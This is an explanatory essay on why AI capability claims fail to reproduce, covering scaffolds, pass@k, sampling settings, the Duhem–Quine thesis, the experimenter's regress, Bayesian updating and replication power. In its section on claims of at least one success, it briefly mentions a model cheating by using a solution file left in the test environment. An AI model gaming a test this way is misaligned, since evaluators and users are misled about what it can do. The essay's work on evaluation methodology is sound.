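# When a model's reported capability cannot be reproduced: contradiction, non-reproduction and undefined outcomes

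## What a capability claim says and how a reproduction can end

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI model reaches a stated result on stated tasks under a stated procedure. Developers publish such claims with most new models, usually as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Independent evaluators, government institutes, competitors and prospective customers then run some of the same tests. A reproduction attempt is a new run, usually by someone other than the developer, meant to obtain the claimed result.

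Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 70 of 100 programming tasks, and an outside tester runs the tasks and gets 60. The developer may have made a mistake or exaggerated. But the 60 may also fall short of the 70 without refuting it. A gap of ten tasks in a hundred might even be due to chance, which is a question for statistics. The 60 may also not be a valid score, if some of the runs crashed and left nothing to mark. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the developer claimed, and "our model solves 70 of 100 tasks" doesn't specify most of that.

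### The parts of a claim

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats the tested system as the subject of the capability claim. The description covers what identifies the system (name, version, any fine-tuning) and the background conditions it ran under, such as settings, tools and limits on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Adding the tasks, the number of attempts and the marking turns the developer's sentence into something like the middle column below.

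| Part | In the example | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The March release, extended reasoning on | A claim about a product name, which may cover several models |
| Tasks | All 100 tasks in the set's second edition | A claim about some tasks of this kind |
| Scaffold | The developer's own, with a command line and a file editor | A claim that some software gets the model to 70 |
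| Attempts | One per task | A claim that the model solves 70 tasks in one try each, or in fifty |
| Compute budget | Two million tokens per task | A claim that the model solves 70 tasks at some price |
| Scoring rule | The code passes every hidden test | A claim that somebody found 70 answers good enough |
| Score | 70 | A claim that the model is good at programming |

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and repeated turns. The scaffold alone can account for a gap like the one in the example. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Software can also change scores on simpler tests. Batzner, Nelaturu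 and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, note that the older model LLaMA 65B has two published scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because evaluators used different software.

The number of attempts also changes the claim. Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k succeed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Suppose the model in the example always solves 55 of the 100 tasks, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 15 on one try in three. With one attempt per task, it averages 60. With ten attempts and credit for any success, it gets about 70. If it has to succeed all ten times, it gets about 55. The developer and the tester could therefore report different scores for this model and both be correct.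 Gaps can be larger in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 34.4% for pass@1, 52.9% for pass@5 and 15.5% for pass^5, based on ten runs of one coding agent on 500 tasks.

A capability claim also includes the model's sampling settings. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token; at zero, the model should always choose the most likely one. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero, in the same scaffold. Even at temperature zero, another model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs, because the software and hardware that serve a model introduce small variations.

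Many of these choices concern elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can by rewriting prompts, adding tools or raising the reasoning effort. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments, uses the term a little more loosely. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) allows evaluators to elicit only up to the level relevant to their question. Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* accepts measuring either best-case performance or expected real-world use. A developer who spent a month on elicitation and a tester who spent an afternoon may therefore have measured two different but legitimate quantities.

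Published results often omit details of how the model was tested. Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 reporting formats and found that, on average across the formats, only 23% of records give the temperature and 27% the platform that served the model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models and found that 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on. They write that a capability claim without such details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". But a reader who doesn't know the configuration can't tell which one the claim is about.

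### Four forms of claim

Two claims can have all the same parts but be disproved by different evidence. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is completely absent from a model, partially present or robustly present, and calls for research on how to evaluate each. In disputes about reproduction, it helps to sort claims by what would contradict them.

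Some capability claims are only that a model can do something at least once, such as solve task 37, which no model had solved before. One genuine success makes such a claim true, however many later attempts fail. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that zero observed successes do not show that the probability of success is zero. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Contradicting the claim would take evidence that the original success was not genuine. For example, the solution might fail the hidden tests when checked again, or the model might have found a solution file left in the test environment, a form of cheating that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators to look for.

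A score of 70 out of 100 is usually read as a claim that the model succeeds at that rate. To contradict it, a tester needs valid runs under the same conditions whose result differs from 70 by more than chance plausibly allows, and by more than any tolerance, meaning a difference that both sides accepted in advance as agreement. On small tests, chance alone can change the score considerably. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a full rerun of one configuration on 15 customer-service tasks scored 0.867 where the original had scored 0.733, with nothing changed. The claim also depends on which tasks the rate covers. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish the average on a benchmark's own tasks from the average on the wider population of tasks it stands for; more runs make the estimate for the benchmark more precise but provide no information about tasks outside it. So if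 a tester writes 100 new tasks of the same kind and the model solves 60, that is evidence against the wider claim but not against the developer's 70 on the original tasks.

A claim that a model always or never does something is the easiest kind to contradict, because one valid counterexample is enough. Confirming it by testing alone is nearly impossible. For example, a model that succeeds 90% of the time will still get 20 out of 20 with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. Universal claims need stated conditions too. If a developer reports that a model never solves task 80 with a command line alone, a success with a web browser does not contradict that claim.

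When the claim is that the model "beats model B", the tester's 60 may not contradict it. If model B also falls, from 65 to 55, in the tester's set-up, the ranking still holds. Conversely, a tester can reproduce the 70 exactly and contradict the claim by finding that B scores 75 under the same conditions. The ranking can also depend on the conditions, since they can help one model more than another. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search tool to otherwise identical infrastructure reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. How often this happens varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models and found values from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide uncertainty at the low end.

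One model's lead over another can also disappear when both get more attempts per task. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on business tasks. The trained version was clearly better at one attempt per task, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at five attempts and had almost vanished at twenty. The claim that the trained model beats the original is therefore true or doubtful depending on the number of attempts, which a headline would leave out.

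### Contradiction, non-reproduction and undefined outcome

This report uses three labels for the ways a reproduction can miss the claimed result. They are working definitions, and the field has no standard vocabulary. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". All three labels depend on an agreed procedure, meaning the model version, tasks, settings, budget and scoring rules that both sides accept as a test of the claim.

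A contradiction is a valid result, obtained under the conditions stated in the claim, that cannot be true together with the claim. Say the developer claims that the model always solves task 12. The tester follows the stated procedure, and on the seventh run the model hands in code that fails the hidden tests. One of the two statements has to go. (For claims about rates, "cannot be true together" softens into "very improbable together".)

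Non-reproduction means that a valid attempt neither produced the claimed result nor ruled the claim out. If the developer's model solved task 37 once, in a nine-hour run, and the tester's five nine-hour runs all fail, the tester has learned something about how rare success is, but the claim may still be true.

An undefined outcome is an attempt, or a single run within it, that yields nothing the agreed rules can score. Suppose the tester's score of 60 came from a model that solved 60 tasks and failed 28, with the connection to the model dropping on the remaining 12. If the rules don't cover dropped connections, the result could be 60 out of 100 (60%) or 60 out of 88 (68%). Most of the gap between the tester's and developer's scores then depends on how to count 12 runs that contain no evidence about programming ability.

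Evaluators can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how to score runs that produce no result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows, counts API errors and other system errors as unsuccessful trials. Every run can then be scored, but the claim changes, because the score now covers the reliability of the whole service, including outages. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had AI agents recompute the results of social-science papers, and graded wrong and missing numbers separately. A number with the wrong sign or far from the original got an E, and a missing number got an F. The F still lowers the average, but readers can tell that it came from a missing number rather than a wrong one.

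Without such care, undefined outcomes can be recorded as results. Batzner and colleagues reran public evaluations of three models and compared them with the official records answer by answer. On one reasoning test, the Pythia models' official answers were empty, and each was scored zero. In the rerun, the same models produced real answers and scored low, but above zero. On another test, the official run and the rerun followed the same recipe but drew entirely different examples from the same dataset, so the answers could not be compared.

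### A low score under other conditions

If every run behind the score of 60 finished but the tester used a different scaffold, the developer's 70 and the tester's 60 can both be true, each for its own scaffold. A low score under different conditions contradicts only the claim that the reported score holds under those conditions. If the developer never made that claim, the result is at most a non-reproduction.

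This can work in developers' favour. But a developer who announced 70 without naming a scaffold invited people to read the claim broadly, and the tester's 60 counts against that broad reading. The developer should have named the scaffold before the tester published. Nosek and Errington (2020) describe the general pattern in *What is replication?* When a research programme keeps failing to replicate, its researchers can go on narrowing the conditions for their claim until the theory no longer predicts anything. In AI, the same narrowing can end in a score that nobody else can test. The benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in one open scaffold, partly because companies keep changing the scaffolds in their products, and after an update outsiders can no longer reproduce the earlier score.

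Sometimes, though, the narrower claim is correct. Nosek and Errington recall Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts, which showed that nerves signal by releasing a chemical. Loewi and others later failed to repeat it because of the season, which nobody had thought to list among the conditions. He had originally used winter frogs, and the effect is much harder to demonstrate in summer frogs.

### Reproducibility and replicability

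The older terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" cover much of this subject, but they cause trouble because fields define them differently. Nosek and Errington follow the usage in which reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis, and replicability means finding the result again in new data. For years the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, nearly reversed these meanings. It used "replicability" when a different team got the result with the same set-up and "reproducibility" when a different team got it with a different set-up, as *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains. The ACM then swapped the two terms to match the rest of science, according to *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021),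 which also compares definitions from six sources and finds them incompatible. In machine learning, *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "replicability" when a new team writes its own code, possibly with different data, and gets qualitatively similar results.

Neither "reproducibility" nor "replication" fits AI testing well. Marking the developer's saved answers again checks reproducibility in Nosek and Errington's sense. Running the model on the same 100 tasks again is closer to replication, because the new answers are new data. AI researchers commonly call both "reproducing" a score.

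Nosek and Errington propose defining a replication as a study in which any outcome would count as evidence about the original claim, instead of by how closely the study copies the original. A match would raise confidence in the claim, and a mismatch would lower it. By that definition, a run in the tester's own scaffold is a replication only for someone who accepts, before seeing the score, that a 60 would lower their confidence in the developer's reported 70.

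## Why a failed attempt tests more than the claim

A developer whose model scored 70 in its own tests and 60 in someone else's can always blame the other set-up. This may be an excuse, but logic alone cannot rule it out. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why more than a century ago in *Physical Theory and Experiment*.

### Duhem's argument

Refuting a claim looks simple. If the claim is true, a certain result should appear; the result does not appear; so the claim is false. Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens, and it is valid. But the claim that a model solves 70 of 100 tasks predicts nothing about a tester's results by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions, which are the other things that must be true for the test to bear on the claim. One of them is that the marking program works. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and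 the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, write out the argument with these assumptions included. With C for the claim and A for the assumptions, it goes like this:

1. If C, A₁, A₂ … and Aₙ are all true, the tester should get a score close to 70.
2. The tester does not get a score close to 70.
3. Therefore at least one of C, A₁, A₂ … and Aₙ is false.

The argument is still valid, but its conclusion is much weaker. A score of 60 could mean that the claim is false or that the marking program is broken.

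Duhem's example comes from optics. The physicist F. E. Neumann had proposed that in polarized light the vibration is parallel to a certain plane. To refute him, O. Wiener worked out that two crossing beams should produce light and dark bands if Neumann was right, set up the beams, and found no bands. But Wiener's prediction also relied on the rest of accepted optics, including the assumption that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposal could be kept if brightness was measured by potential energy instead. Wiener had therefore refuted only the combination of Neumann's proposal and the rest of accepted optics. The philosopher Willard Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, as Gobo (2021) explains in *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation*, and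 philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and look at each wheel. An AI tester is somewhere in between. Much of a test is ordinary software, and the tester can run the marking program alone on a solution known to be correct. The model is harder to take apart, and the servers it runs on usually belong to the developer. Physicists also examine individual parts as far as they can. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the Higgs boson's discovery, describes physicists testing each auxiliary hypothesis separately and under several conditions, sometimes before the collider was built.

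### What an AI test takes for granted

For the tester's 60 to count against the developer's 70, at least the following have to be true:

- The model that answers the tester's requests is the version that the claim names.
- The tasks are the ones the developer used, and the files and programs they need are all there.
- The scaffold carries the model's commands to the computer, and the results back, without losing or cutting off any of them.
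- The limits on time and tokens are no tighter than the ones behind the 70.
- The prompt makes clear what counts as an answer and what form it should take.
- The marking program accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones.
- Each run that counts as a failure was a real attempt, rather than a dropped connection.
- The gap is too large to be chance.

How risky these assumptions are depends partly on what the developer has published. If the scaffold is public, the tester only has to assume that it was installed properly, which is easy to check. If not, the tester has to assume that the choice of scaffold makes no difference, which experiments on test settings often contradict.

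Some assumptions concern the model's inner workings, and a tester may not be able to check them. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of thinking that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability being tested. The failure may instead come from an irrelevant demand in the task, too little computation during the test, or interference inside the model. As an example of interference, they cite research on small networks trained to do a kind of arithmetic, in which a network had already learned a general method while memorized answers were still causing errors in its output.

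Their example of a dispute about task demands shows how two sides can accept the same scores and still disagree. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match people on letter analogy puzzles, such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell gave models the same kind of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. The two groups therefore disagreed about an auxiliary assumption, namely whether a test of analogy may also require counting.

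Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, put the problem into a formula. A model's score φ on a question is

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

where θ is the model's capability on that question and ε is random error. The terms in between are shifts due to the phrasing of the question (x), settings such as temperature (h) and the context, such as standing instructions to the model (c). The dots leave room for others. Running the test many times averages out ε, but the shifts remain.

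If the developer and the tester ran the same model, subtracting one score from the other cancels θ. Under this formula, the gap between 70 and 60 consists entirely of shifts and chance, unless one side made a reporting mistake. If the gap is too large to be chance, at least one of the scores is a poor measure of θ, but the subtraction doesn't show which. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state what they mean by capability and what they assume about the shifts. An evaluator might assume, for example, that the effects of different natural phrasings average out to zero. Checking that would require many phrasings of each question, and most benchmarks include only one.

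### The experimenter's regress

When an attempt fails, the next question is whether the tester's set-up was adequate. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist of science Harry Collins argued that at the frontier of research there may be no independent way to find out. His main case was the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that Einstein's theory predicts.

In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that his detector, a large aluminium bar, was picking up about seven signals a day, far more than cosmologists thought possible. Six other experiments looked for gravitational waves and found nothing. But *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's chapter, reports that Weber criticized all six, and that Weber's own critics found fault with five of them. To know whether the six detectors were good enough, physicists had to know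 whether a good detector would pick up waves, which was what they disagreed about. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, by his main opponent, the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin (1999), summarizes it as the idea that a correct outcome is one obtained with a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

A developer who will accept a tester's set-up as sound only if it yields about 70 is using the same circular reasoning. To avoid this, the two sides need a way to judge the set-up that doesn't depend on the disputed score.

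Physicists check an instrument by calibrating it, which means feeding it a signal they already understand. Some of Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses into their detectors and eventually persuaded him to do the same. Their detectors turned out to be at least as sensitive as his. Collins argues that the calibration counted against Weber only because Weber accepted it. He could have objected that an electric pulse at one end of a bar is too unlike a wave that acts on the whole bar.

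The equivalent in AI is to run an older model, whose score nobody disputes, in the tester's set-up. If it gets its usual score, most of the set-up is probably working. But the developer can object, much as Weber could have, that the older model never worked on a task for nine hours or opened a web browser, so the check didn't test the parts that may have failed. A closer substitute would be to take the commands from one of the developer's successful runs and replay them in the tester's environment. If the marking program then rejects the solution, the environment or the marking is at fault, not the model.

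Collins found that the scientists he interviewed judged the rival experiments by the experimenters' reputations, the size of their laboratories and even their nationality. He inferred that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the matter. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, since people may use bad criteria when good ones exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, Franklin replies that physicists have rational ways to validate a result, such as checking their instruments and eliminating sources of error one by one. Collins says he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible, so he and Franklin may disagree less than their quarrel suggests.

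The regress also matters much less when success is easy to recognize. Collins studied physicists who often failed to build copies of a new type of laser, but he admitted, in a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that nobody ever doubted when a laser was working. Success is similarly clear in many AI tasks. If the model's code passes a sound set of hidden tests in the tester's laboratory, the set-up was good enough for that task and needs no calibration, but a failure would still be ambiguous.

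By 1975, most physicists had decided that Weber was wrong. Gobo recounts that in September 2015 a new generation of detectors measured gravitational waves from a collision of two black holes. This confirmed that the waves exist, but it did not support Weber's claim to have detected seven signals a day. Similarly, if next year's model solves 70 of the tasks, that will show that some model can, but it will not support the claim about this year's model.

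### How far one failure should lower belief

A failure that cannot settle a question can still be evidence. Earp and Trafimow make this precise with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write T for "the original result is true" and F for "the replication failed". Then

P(T | F) / P(not T | F) = P(T) / P(not T) × P(F | T) / P(F | not T)

After a failed attempt to reproduce a result, the odds that the result is true are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the failure if the result is true divided by its probability if the result is false. Earp and Trafimow imagine an admirer of the original researcher who starts with odds of 50 to 1 on the result. If a failure is half as probable when the result is true as when it is false, the odds drop to 25 to 1, and the admirer is still nearly certain. But after ten failures with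 ratios between 0.5 and 0.8, the odds are 0.54 to 1, and the admirer should think the result almost twice as likely to be false as true.

They add that better replications have lower ratios, because a good set-up rarely fails when the result is true. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry notes that they never say exactly what makes a set-up good. One way to fill this gap is to consider the chance of failure separately for sound and unsound set-ups.

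Suppose a reader gives the developer's claim a probability of 0.8. If the claim is true, a sound set-up fails to show it with probability 0.1, through bad luck, and a faulty set-up fails with probability 0.9. If the claim is false, any set-up fails with probability 0.95. (The other 0.05 covers lucky runs and marking errors.) The reader thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the tester's set-up is sound. Then the probability of failure, if the claim is true, is

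0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

The prior odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Multiplying 4 by 0.34/0.95 gives 1.43, which is a probability of 0.59. The same method gives the other values here:

| What the tester reports | Belief in the claim, starting from 0.80 |
|---|---|
| One failure, set-up certainly faulty | 0.79 |
| One failure, 0.7 chance that the set-up is sound | 0.59 |
| One failure, 0.98 chance that the set-up is sound | 0.33 |
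| Two failures in independent set-ups, each with a 0.7 chance | 0.34 |
| Two failures in set-ups that share any fault, 0.7 chance | 0.53 |
| Ten failures in set-ups that share any fault, 0.7 chance | 0.41 |
| One success, 0.7 chance that the set-up is sound | 0.98 |

One failure in a carefully checked set-up lowers belief in the claim about as much as two failures in independent weak ones, and more than ten failures in set-ups that share the same possible fault. In AI testing, set-ups often share possible faults because evaluators borrow each other's software. If five groups all run the model in one public scaffold that cuts off long outputs, they have found the same fault five times. Multiplying their ratios together would wrongly treat each failure as independent evidence against the claim.

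The calculation also shows how much a failure counts against the set-up and how much against the claim. After one failure in the weak set-up, the probability that the set-up is sound falls from 0.70 to 0.41, a bigger drop than the claim's. In the strong set-up it falls only from 0.98 to 0.94, and the failure counts almost entirely against the claim. So Duhem was right that logic alone can't show which assumption is false after a failure, but what people knew about the assumptions beforehand can make one far more likely to be false than another.

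The developer and the tester may not agree on the 0.7 probability that the set-up is sound. A developer who puts it at only 0.3 should still give the claim a probability of 0.74 after the failure, while a tester who puts it at 0.98 should give the claim 0.33. Both have reasoned correctly from the same score. Bayes's theorem won't settle the dispute, but it shows that they disagree about the set-up, so they can test the marking program instead of arguing about the model. Neither may lower the estimate of the set-up twice, first because the score was disappointing and then again in the formula, since that would bring back Collins's circle.

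### Can a claim escape every refutation?

This seems to let developers keep any claim indefinitely by blaming the set-up for each failed attempt. Earp and Trafimow quote the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that anyone with enough imagination could save any theory by adjusting the background knowledge around it. Karl Popper, who made refutability the mark of science, also conceded that no theory can be conclusively disproved.

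Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that critics have misread Duhem. His argument that nobody can conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis doesn't imply that some adjustment elsewhere will always save it. Someone still has to find an adjustment that works. A developer who blames the tester's scaffold is predicting that fixing it will raise the score. If the tester fixes it and gets the same score, the developer can no longer blame the scaffold.

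Duhem expected what he called good sense to eventually lead scientists to stop making excuses. Jean-Baptiste Biot spent years patching up the theory that light consists of particles. He gave up after Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, although logic alone would have allowed him to continue. Duhem also warned that vanity makes physicists too lenient towards their own systems and too severe towards other people's. A company with a product to sell has even more reason to be lenient, so it would be unwise to rely on good sense alone.

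A firmer answer is to make the claimant name conditions that are sufficient for the result. Earp and Trafimow think that an original investigator who calls a replication incompetent should be able to say exactly when the effect ought to appear. If several independent laboratories then create those conditions and still don't find it, the effect at least depends on something the investigator has not identified. Simmons (2016), in *What I Want Our Field To Prioritize*, allows a researcher three responses to a failed replication: show that the finding does replicate under conditions specified in advance, specify the conditions so that someone else can try, or concede. Simmons himself conceded a finding he had reported with Leif Nelson, that hard-to-read fonts change how people predict the results of sports matches. One of their studies used 2 games and 181 participants, and another team could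 not reliably repeat the result with 20 games and 12,449 participants.

For AI, this means the developer publishes a recipe that should get anyone about 70. A developer who can't supply one has reported something that happened once and given no reason to expect it to happen again.

Adding conditions to a claim after a failed replication is more suspect, but it can still be useful. Frances Rauscher reported that listening to Mozart improves spatial ability, and others could not confirm it. She answered that the effect concerned only a particular kind of spatial task, which the later studies had not used. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes how the philosopher Uljana Feest uses this case against Collins. The dispute exposed an unstated assumption, which experimenters could then test. So a developer may say, after seeing the 60, that the 70 requires a web browser, but that is a new,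 narrower claim that needs its own test.

Departing from the original procedure can improve a test. In a well-known psychology experiment, students with stopwatches timed how fast people walked out of the laboratory. A team that failed to replicate the finding used laser beams instead. Earp and Trafimow argue that the better instrument makes the replication more valid. A tester who fixes a marking program that had been accepting wrong answers also departs from the developer's procedure, but the resulting lower score is more believable than the original.

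Trafimow (2017), in *Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, points out that auxiliary assumptions can explain away successes as easily as failures. The developer's 70 also depends on a marking program, and on the assumption that the solutions had not leaked into the training data. In the worked example, a success raised belief to 0.98 because a false claim would produce one only 5% of the time. If leaked solutions made that 50%, a success would raise belief only from 0.80 to 0.84. Anyone who dismisses the tester's result because something might have gone wrong has to let others dismiss the developer's result for the same reason. Trafimow's favourite counterexample to the idea that negative results are weak is the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, and did not detect it. Physicists took this as an exceptionally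 strong case against the ether.

Nosek and Errington's definition of a replication is fair in the same way, because it requires either outcome to count as evidence. A success and a failure needn't change belief by equal amounts. The changes in the example were 0.18 and 0.21, but they could have been far apart. Nosek and Errington require a commitment to take either outcome seriously, and they warn against deciding what counts as a replication after the results are in. By then, people who like the claim can dismiss a failure as "not a real replication" and welcome a success from the same set-up. If the developer has dismissed a run in advance, that run only tests how widely the result generalizes, so the developer can't advertise a high score from it as a successful replication. Nosek and Errington accept, though, that a procedure can malfunction in ways that nobody notices until afterwards,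 and their only remedy for the resulting arguments is to replicate again.

### Claims that nobody can test again

Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that current claims about language models reasoning their way to new science fail Popper's standard, because outsiders have no way to refute them. Companies keep updating their models, so the version used may no longer exist, and then even the original team could not repeat its experiment from a complete transcript. Researchers usually don't publish the transcripts, so nobody can tell how much of a discovery came from the model and how much from the scientist's prompts. They seldom report failed attempts either. And since the training data are secret, a result that looks new may be a paraphrase of something in them. Mossel proposes that every such discovery be published with the training code, the training data in searchable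 form, the model itself and the full transcript.

If the version that scored 70 is no longer available, a tester who fails to reproduce the score on its successor is using a set-up that is certainly faulty. In the example, that failure lowers belief in the claim only from 0.80 to 0.79. Simmons distinguishes history, which is about what happened, from science, which is about what happens next. A withdrawn model's score belongs to history, because people can inspect the records, if there are any, but can't run the test.

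Still, Mossel's conclusion is too strong for many claims. Two of his own examples are DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which the company credited with new methods for multiplying matrices, and GNoME, which it credited with 2.2 million new crystal structures. Mossel reports that other researchers found some of the AlphaTensor methods by standard search, and that chemists showed many of the crystals to be unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. These critics could challenge the claims by examining the output, without all four things on Mossel's list. What has to be public depends on the claim. Outsiders may be able to tell that a solution is correct from the solution alone. They need the transcript to test whether the model found it without help, and the training data to test whether it was new to the model. To test a claimed success rate of 70%, they need continued access to the exact model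 version and a record of every attempt, including failures.

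## When two scores differ by more than chance

A developer and a tester who disagree about the scaffold can still calculate, and agree on, how often chance alone would produce a gap like the one between 70 and 60. *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication* (Hedges and Schauer, 2019) uses a method from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines the results of several studies.

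### The gap and its uncertainty

Write T₁ and T₂ for the two results, and v₁ and v₂ for their variances, which measure how much each result would vary by chance if someone repeated the study. Then

Q = (T₁ − T₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

If both studies measure the same true value, Q exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. A score that is a proportion p of n tasks has variance p(1 − p)/n. The variance is 0.0021 for the developer's 70 out of 100 and 0.0024 for the tester's 60, so Q is 0.1²/0.0045, or about 2.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. If the tester had scored 50, Q would be about 8.7, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 0.3% of the time. These figures treat the runs as independent, as if each side had drawn its own 100 tasks from a large pool.

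A 95% confidence interval gives more information than Q. It is a range around an estimate, calculated so that 95% of such ranges, over many studies, would contain the true value. It extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, where the standard error is the square root of the variance. The interval for the gap runs from −3 to 23 points when the scores are 70 and 60, and from 7 to 33 points when they are 70 and 50.

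Suppose the two sides agreed in advance on a tolerance of 5 points. If the whole interval lies more than 5 points from zero, the scores contradict each other, provided the tester kept to the agreed procedure. If the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, they agree. Any other result is undecided. The score of 50 therefore contradicts the claim, but the score of 60 is only a non-reproduction, because the true gap could be zero or 20 points. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) similarly sorts its results into equivalent, shifted and indeterminate, also with a 5-point margin.

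Two shortcuts give wrong answers here. One is to draw an interval around each score and check whether the intervals overlap. Anderson and Maxwell (2016) warn in *There's More Than One Way to Conduct a Replication Study* that results can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. For example, the interval for a score of 70 (61 to 79) overlaps the interval for a score of 55 (45 to 65), but the interval for the difference runs from 2 to 28, which excludes zero. The other shortcut is to check whether the tester's interval contains the developer's score. If the developer reports 70 and the tester gets 60, the tester's interval ends just short of 70. This looks like a contradiction only because the check treats the developer's 70 as exact, which would be fair if the developer had promised a true success rate of at least 70% instead of reporting the result of one run.

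One reason to allow a tolerance is that even physicists' measurements of constants disagree by more than chance, as Hedges points out in *The Statistics of Replication* (2019). For a set of recent estimates of the gravitational constant, Q is 319, when chance would give about 13. Physicists suspect small biases in the experiments and underestimated errors, rather than variation in gravity itself. The Particle Data Group, which compiles results in particle physics, treats a small excess as negligible. Allowing for that excess raises the threshold for Q between two studies from 3.84 to 4.76, and a looser convention in medicine raises it to 6.06. The scores of 70 and 50 differ by either standard. A tolerance in points avoids a problem with these conventions, which measure a gap relative to the noise and so can count a trivial gap as a failure when the test is very large. With 10,000 tasks per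 run, for example, scores of 70% and 68% would give a Q of about 9.

### Why one rerun is rarely enough

Suppose the model's true success rate is 70% in the developer's set-up and 60% in the tester's. With 100 tasks per run, Q will exceed 3.84 only about 32% of the time. The probability of detecting a real difference of a given size is called the test's power. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which takes about 353 tasks per run for this 10-point drop. For a 20-point drop, 100 tasks per run give about 84% power.

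The tester cannot make up for a small original test by running a huge one. The variance of the difference between the two scores is the sum of their variances, and adding tasks to the tester's run reduces only the tester's share. Even if the tester ran unlimited tasks, the developer's 100 tasks would limit the power to detect a 10-point drop to about 59%.

Hedges and Schauer prove a general version of this for studies that measure an effect, such as the difference between a treated group and a control group. In AI, the closest equivalent is one model's lead over another. Suppose a developer tests two models on 353 tasks, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point lead, and reports that model A beats model B by 70% to 60%. A tester runs the same number of tasks in a set-up where the true lead is zero. Q has only a 51% chance of detecting a difference between the two leads, because each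 lead has its own error and the variance of the comparison is therefore twice that of either lead. If the original study had 90% power, the comparison has 63%. To give the comparison 80% power, each study needs about 98%, or roughly 725 tasks per model in this example.

These are best cases because they assume the lead has vanished entirely. If it has only halved, and the original study had 80% power, the comparison's power cannot exceed 29% however many tasks the tester runs. Hedges and Schauer conclude that a single replication can rarely settle whether a result replicates, though it still adds information about the size of the effect.

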